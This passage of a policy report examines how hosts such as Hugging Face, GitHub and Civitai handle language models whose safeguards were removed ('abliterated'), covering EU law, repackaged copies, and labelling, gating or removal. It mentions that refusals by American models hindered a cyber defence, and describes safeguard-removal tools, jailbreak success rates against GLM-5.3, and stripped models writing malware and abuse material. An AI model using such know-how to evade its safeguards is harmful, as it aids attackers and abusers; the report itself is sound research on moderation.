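Differences in marketing don't explain why other models stayed up. Stokel-Walker found several models that other accounts were still advertising for offensive cyber use in November. The makers of one, another derivative of GLM-5.3, claimed that it had produced working keyloggers and ransomware in tests. On the most natural reading of the policy, these models violate it at least as clearly as the one Hugging Face removed. The company may have acted on a complaint about a single model without looking for similar ones, which would fit a system that relies on user reports, but nothing public confirms this.

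Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026, so it will probably enforce its rules selectively, whatever they are. Most of these models don't advertise a criminal purpose, and Hugging Face has given no sign that it considers the tag itself a violation.

Outsiders also can't count takedowns by noting which models vanish. An uploader called Triangle104 and all the models under that name disappeared from Hugging Face some time after March 2026, apparently without public explanation. The company could have suspended the account, but the owner could equally have deleted or renamed it. Treating every repository that goes missing between two surveys as a takedown would probably overestimate how much the company moderates.

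### Does any host test what people upload?

No host is publicly known to look for removed safeguards by comparing the weights of uploads with official releases or by running refusal tests. Hugging Face's malware scans protect people who download models, and they can see Protect AI's results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a page by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. An abliterated model with no malware in its files can pass these scans.

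Hugging Face's moderation guidance relies on people flagging models. In 2023 the company said it was researching which models had the highest potential for misuse, so it may have run tests that it hasn't published. A host might also keep such tests secret because uploaders could tune their models to pass them. The lack of any public sign of testing is therefore weak evidence that hosts don't test models internally. It is stronger evidence that no host uses such tests to label models for visitors, because visitors would see the labels.

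The October takedown doesn't suggest systematic testing either. The sibling model's page advertised its low refusal rate, and a prompt test should have flagged the model easily.

### GitHub, Civitai and other hosts

GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, explicitly prohibits projects that encourage people to use large language models or other synthetic media tools to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges each project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. The rule would cover a model whose safeguards had been removed if somebody promoted it for one of these purposes, but not if its maker had only removed its refusals.

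GitHub matters here more for hosting tools than for hosting models. It hosts Heretic, the program that automates abliteration. GitHub's malware rules allow "dual-use" security content, which can help both attackers and defenders, and GitHub assumes that the people behind such content have good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a project to disrupt an ongoing attack. These rules concern exploits rather than AI models, but a program like Heretic is similar because its developer presents it as a general tool and people use it for both good and harmful purposes.

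The permissive wording came out of a dispute in 2021, when GitHub removed demonstration code for attacking Microsoft Exchange, a mail server, through flaws that hacking groups were already exploiting. Security researchers objected that publishing such code after a fix is out is normal practice, and some suspected that GitHub was protecting a product of its owner, Microsoft. According to Gorwa and Veale, a first draft of the new policy would have banned malware that supported active attacks. After consulting users, GitHub settled on a narrower rule against using GitHub's servers to deliver malware in attacks.

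GitHub has been stricter with tools that have only one obvious use. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. It left up a general face-swapping tool that people also used for abuse, although GitHub seems to have required users to log in to download the tool for about a year. A language model with its safeguards removed is closer to the face-swapping tool, since it can still do everything else that the official release can.

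In May 2025, Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, responded to pressure from payment processors by announcing a ban on models that imitate real people. Users had already begun saving the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found many of them on Hugging Face. The ban has no direct bearing on refusal in language models, but it shows that a host can remove a whole category of models at once when its income is at risk. The ban also had a clear boundary, since a model either imitates a real person or doesn't, whereas refusal is a matter of degree.

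Much less is known about Ollama's registry and ModelScope, a large Chinese hub. Gorwa and Veale's three case studies cover Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, and Stokel-Walker's investigation is about Hugging Face. It is unclear whether either host has a written rule on stripped models or has ever removed one. The lack of evidence is probably due more to where researchers have looked than to how these hosts behave.

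### Companies that sell access

People can use some stripped models without downloading them from a hub. Abliteration.ai hosts modified open-weight models, including GLM-5.3, and lets customers query them from a browser or their own software. The company says it wants to help defenders move quickly by letting them imitate attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

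Abliteration.ai runs the model itself, so it can see each request and could block some of them, whereas a hub loses control of a model once somebody downloads it. The company offers a moderation layer that lets customers add their own restrictions, and it is working on ways to prevent violence. When SC Media described it, the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so customers could get a model without refusals without the company reliably knowing who they were.

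Outside auditors of such a service can't calculate the rank-one share without the weights, or the refusal gap without the activations, so they would have to send harmful prompts and read the answers. That may hardly matter here, because the company advertises what it has done. A less open provider could offer a stripped model under an ordinary name, and its customers would have no files to compare with the official release.

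### What the law requires of a host

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets the clearest duties. It covers hosting services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Under Article 16, a host must let anyone easily report, by electronic means, content they consider illegal. The report should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location. The host must then make a careful decision and tell the person who reported the content what it decided.

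A report can also change the host's legal position. Article 6 protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about. If a report makes the illegality clear enough for a careful host to recognise without a detailed legal examination, the host counts as knowing about the content and has to act quickly to keep its protection.

Article 16 applies to illegal content, which the Act defines by reference to other EU and national laws. The Act does not itself make a model illegal for answering harmful requests. If somebody reports an abliterated model with proof that it complies with 95% of harmful prompts, the host has to consider the report, but unless the model breaks some other law, Article 16 does not oblige the host to remove it.

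Some national laws may fill this gap. Gorwa and Veale point to the United Kingdom, which is outside the EU but has unusually broad offences. One covers spreading information likely to be useful to a terrorist, and they think a language model able to rephrase a terrorist training manual would probably qualify. Another covers data that someone can convert into an indecent image of a child, which could include some image models. Neither offence depends on whether anyone removed the model's safeguards, so an official release with weak refusals might also be covered.

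The Digital Services Act doesn't require a hub to look for stripped models, because Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor what users upload. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with care. But if it finds something plainly illegal, it then knows about it and has to act.

Article 17 also requires a host to give the uploader a statement of reasons when it removes content, reduces its visibility or suspends an account, whether for illegality or for a breach of the host's own terms. Article 14 requires the host to enforce those terms diligently, objectively and proportionately. Hugging Face's policy accordingly lets users complain about a moderation decision or take it to a certified out-of-court dispute body. These rules don't oblige the company to answer journalists, so the uploader of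 the GLM-5.3 model may have received a reason that the public hasn't seen. Platforms above a small size must also send their statements of reasons to a public European Commission database, which would be a better way to track removals than watching for missing pages.

The Act's heaviest duties, which include assessing the risks a service creates for society, apply only to platforms that the Commission designates as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023. Hugging Face published no figure, but Gorwa and Veale estimated that it was probably below the threshold, based on web traffic of about 18 million visits a month worldwide. Hugging Face has grown since, and whether it now reaches the threshold depends partly on whether software that downloads models automatically counts as a user.

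The EU's AI Act fits hubs less well. Gorwa and Veale, writing about the draft, concluded that a hub would be neither the developer nor the user of the models it stores. It might count as a distributor, but treating it as one would conflict with the rules that protect hosts from liability for what users upload. They still expected that regulators could order takedowns through the EU's general powers over unsafe products.

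In the United States, the best-established removal procedure is for copyright. A rights holder sends a notice, the host takes the material down, and the uploader can object. Hugging Face's policy then gives the rights holder 14 business days to take legal action. A model's lack of refusals doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, though a developer might try this procedure against a derivative that broke its licence.

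NPR reported that members of the House of Representatives attended a demonstration of abliterated models in late April 2026. A counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, which the Department of Homeland Security supports, organised the event. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, one of the members, said it was frightening how readily available the software was. NPR did not mention any bill that would place duties on hosts, though one may have been drafted.

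## What would labelling, restricting or removing them achieve?

A host can act only on the repositories it stores, and most repositories of stripped models hold copies. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports about 2.4 compressed copies for every original on Hugging Face. Each compressed copy contains a full set of weights under another account's name, so it keeps working if the host deletes the original. In tests by Lin and colleagues, compressed models answered 68.1% of harmful prompts, nearly as many as the 71.9% answered by the models they came from.

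One producer, huihui-ai, published 192 original models, and other accounts made about 1,800 compressed copies of them. That is an average of more than nine copies each, compared with about 1.9 for other producers' originals. Deleting all 192 originals would leave the copies in place, which make up about 90% of the combined repositories.

Copies also reach other hosts, sometimes without any action by the uploader, because many smaller platforms mirror Hugging Face's models. Lin and colleagues searched five of these platforms for the 11,598 models they had classified as uncensored and found 3,826 (33%) on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473, ModelScope had 1,670, and the other three had 162 in total. The search matched models by author and name, so it would have missed renamed copies. The 11,598 also include official releases that nobody had altered, so the share for models whose safeguards were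 deliberately removed could be higher or lower.

### The accounts behind the copies

Acting against the three accounts that published the most compressed copies would reach about four times as many repositories as acting against the 22 leading producers of originals. The three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, with 2,905 from mradermacher, 936 from Triangle104 and 364 from RichardErkhov. Production of originals is much less concentrated, and 61% of producers have published only one. The 22 leading producers account for 31% of originals, or roughly 1,080 repositories.

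The number of repositories removed overstates the effect on availability, because a model stays available as long as one usable copy survives. Suppose a model has three compressed copies, each with a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts. If the host removed everything those accounts published, all three copies would disappear in only about 14% of cases (0.52³), and someone else could still compress the original. Popular models are the most likely to survive. For example, Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model, and community accounts published 73 repackaged versions of it.

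Closing a repackager's account can also remove many unrelated models. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, of which 364, or about 1.4%, are uncensored copies. The survey gives 6%, which doesn't match its own counts. Instead of closing the account, a host could remove the individual copies or ask the owner to stop converting models that are on a list of confirmed uncensored ones.

### Could others take over the repackaging?

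Other people could easily do the technical work of the three largest accounts that repackage uncensored models. Lin and colleagues list several public compression tools, including one that runs on Hugging Face. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 repackaging accounts, and about a quarter of the producers also publish compressed copies. The three largest accounts made 4,205 copies in a little over two years. The other thousand or so would each have to publish about four more to match that.

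Replacing the service these accounts provide would be harder. The mradermacher team uses a partly automated process and takes requests from the public, with about 3,000 discussions so far. Without the team, somebody else would have to notice each obscure new model, convert it and pay for the computing. If the three accounts were closed, then most likely new copies of popular models would appear quickly, while many little-used models would remain available only in their original form, which is too large for most laptops.

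The disappearance of the Triangle104 account from Hugging Face, whatever the reason, offers a way to test what removal achieves. 10a Labs says the account's 936 copies still exist as further copies elsewhere, but doesn't report how many it found. A researcher could take the list of 936, check which models still have a compressed version on the hub, and count how many of those versions appeared after the account disappeared.

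### What people build with stripped models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* also searched GitHub for software that uses or recommends an uncensored model and found 1,643 applications. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% are document-processing software. A language model classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classified the other 1,232 as ambiguous. No human checked these labels, and the study reports no harmless category, so a program that summarises documents would count as ambiguous.

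Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues examined a different sample, 229 GitHub applications, and judged 14 of them (6%) malicious. They considered most of the others to be locally run services with benign purposes. The 6% figure makes the automatic classifier's 25% look uncertain, but it doesn't prove the classifier was wrong, because the two studies used different search terms and different definitions of an uncensored model.

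Neither percentage measures how much harm people do with these models. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) in total, an average of seven each, so most probably have few users. People who commit crimes with a stripped model also have little reason to publish their code. But Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites running on uncensored models, and one, the erotic role-play service Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users. It ran on compressed copies of two models from the uncensored Dolphin family. At least one of those copies came from a repackager outside the three largest.

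Hugging Face may not be the most important source for developers. Of the applications on GitHub, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Ollama has its own model registry but can also run models from other sources, so 43% is an upper limit on the share whose documentation points to the registry. Dolphin models power 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to their presence in Ollama's registry, where a developer can install one with a single command. Deleting the same models from Hugging Face wouldn't affect installations from Ollama's registry.

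The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise accelerated from mid-2025, several months before Heretic increased the supply of stripped models. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to convenience than to the number of models available. If so, making stripped models less convenient to obtain should reduce their use. But the study doesn't compare this growth with that of AI applications in general, which may have been just as fast.

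### Does easy access add users?

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that freely available stripped models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Lin and colleagues want hosts to check uploads instead of waiting for users to report them.

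Woodward's argument depends on there being people who would download a stripped model but wouldn't make one, and making one has become very easy. *FT*, The Insider's Russian summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that journalists removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR in a report carried by WXXI News that anyone with internet access and a laptop costing about $400 can now do what used to be a data scientist's job.

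Even so, far more people download stripped models than make them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make over 3,500 models, which had been downloaded more than 13 million times, or about 3,700 times each. Some downloads are automatic or repeated, so the number of people is smaller. These figures support Woodward's view that hubs multiply the number of users, but not his assumption that the users would give up if the hubs acted. Some would spend the ten minutes making their own, though nobody knows what share.

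Weidmann denies that removing refusals is a harm to prevent. He calls the safeguards censorship and says that abliteration merely "turns a model into an answering machine". On this view, the result is a neutral tool, and blame belongs to whoever misuses it. Most of the applications found on GitHub have no evident criminal purpose, which is the strongest point in his favour. However, the Financial Times journalists found that a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote descriptions of child sexual abuse and code for stealing credit card data.

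Young defends releasing his own abliterated models by arguing that comparable ones are already public. He found that other people had published stripped versions of nine of the ten official releases he edited. He found none for the tenth, OLMo-2-32B, and gated his own five versions of it. The gate approves everyone automatically, and he acknowledges that it records who downloads the models but "does not limit who can obtain the weights". He withheld five versions of Gemma 2 because Google's terms may forbid sharing them.

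His argument is more persuasive for an uploader than for a host. An individual who holds back one more abliterated Qwen achieves almost nothing, because it would add little to what people can already get. A hub can act on all the abliterated Qwen models it stores, and if it accepted the same reasoning for every upload, it would never have grounds to restrict any of them. But other hosts would still have copies, so even thorough action by one hub would only make the models harder to find.

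Andy Arditi, whose research laid the foundations for abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about whether hubs should carry such models.

### Do defenders need them?

Stripped models also have legitimate uses. Young says researchers need a fixed set of them to test detectors and defences, because repeating an edit on different hardware doesn't always produce the same model. Security teams can use them to imitate attackers, the purpose Abliteration.ai advertises. According to SC Media, some cybersecurity firms find them valuable for this, while others prefer to fine-tune ordinary models. However, safety expert Andrew Yoon compares abliterated models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm.

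When autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, refusals by American models hindered the company's response, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). In The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng calls this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. The model Hugging Face used was an ordinary release with its safeguards still in place. The incident therefore supports keeping open-weight models available, but it is much weaker evidence on whether defenders need versions without safeguards.

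### The stakes with a more capable model

How much a host should care about a stripped model depends on what the official release can do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. In a test on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a second test, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while two other leading open-weight models never succeeded.

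Attacks with such a model can also be cheap. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a trial in which the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and cost $20.40 at the developer's prices.

The weak safeguards on the official release of GLM-5.3 matter more than the abliterated copies do, which weakens the case for removing those copies. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. A deceptive prompt worked 64% of the time and another simple method 92%, and neither required any change to the weights. Abliteration was more thorough, cutting refusals to 6% in one test, but an attacker with only the official release would still succeed most of the time. Removal would make more difference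 for a release whose refusals were hard to get around by prompting. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its comparisons should be treated with caution, though a US government centre separately judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Running GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware notes. Anyone with the hardware to run it probably has most of what they need to remove its safeguards. People without that hardware can rent a version with the safeguards removed from Abliteration.ai, a service that hubs can't control. Much smaller models are common, and 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. These run on ordinary laptops but are unlikely to match GLM-5.3 at hacking. A hub with few reviewers would do best to start with derivatives of the most capable releases, because there are fewer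 of them to check and each correct decision prevents more harm.

### Labels, gates, search and removal

Neither Lin and colleagues nor 10a Labs measured how downloads change when a host labels, gates, hides or removes a model, so the comparison below is based on reasoning about how each action works.

| Response | What the detector has to establish | Cost of a false flag | People mainly affected |
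|---|---|---|---|
| label | how the model answers harmful prompts | a misleading warning, which the host can correct | users who want a model that refuses |
| gating | that the model has lost its refusal | extra steps for users, and failed automatic downloads | casual and anonymous users |
| exclusion from search | that the model has lost its refusal | the maker loses new users, perhaps without noticing | people browsing the hub |
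| removal | lost refusal, a breach of a written rule, and which other repositories hold copies | the model disappears, and software that downloads it stops working | everyone, including researchers |

Labelling a model can require less evidence than restricting or removing it if the label reports only a measurement, such as the share of harmful prompts that the model and its official release each answered. Such a label would be accurate even for a fine-tune that lost its refusals by accident, because it doesn't depend on what the uploader intended. It would help a company choosing a model for its customers. A label is most useful when the model card doesn't mention the change. It would do little to prevent misuse, because someone looking for a model without safeguards would treat it as a recommendation.

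Gating deters people who don't want to log in or share their contact details, and it leaves a record that investigators could use after a crime. Automatic approval lets in anyone willing to register, and manual approval is normally up to the uploader, who has no reason to turn anyone away. An approved user can also publish an ungated copy, so a host would have to gate the compressed copies too.

Excluding a model from search leaves its address working, so researchers can still repeat published experiments and existing applications keep running. The measure would mainly affect people who come across stripped models while browsing. It wouldn't affect those who follow a link from elsewhere, and Lin and colleagues found 32 listings on three underground forums that mentioned a total of 61 uncensored models. A false flag could do lasting damage to an honest developer, whose model would lose its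 audience without the developer knowing why, unless the host told them.

Removal is the only one of these measures that stops every new download from a repository, and it has the least room for error. If 1% of uploaded models had been stripped of their safeguards, the best combined audit would flag about 12 intact models for each stripped one, so a host would also need a prompt test and a human decision before it could reasonably delete a model. It could also keep removed models available to approved researchers for testing detectors.

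Copies make removal less effective, but they also make each review more useful. Once a reviewer confirms that an original is stripped, the host can apply the decision to every copy that names it as a parent or has identical files. For huihui-ai's models, one decision would cover about ten repositories on average. Hosts could also share lists of confirmed models, since a file has the same hash on every platform. When Lin and colleagues sent their findings to six platforms, OpenCSG and WiseModel promised to use them to improve their services. WiseModel had only one of the models, but OpenCSG had 2,473, so its cooperation could matter.

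A hub could measure the effect of these responses with an experiment. It could gate a random half of several hundred confirmed originals, along with their copies, and leave the rest open. After a few months, it would compare downloads for the two groups, including downloads of any new copies. If the new copies made up for most of the lost downloads, they had replaced the restricted versions. If total downloads fell and stayed down, easy access had been attracting extra users, as Woodward argues.
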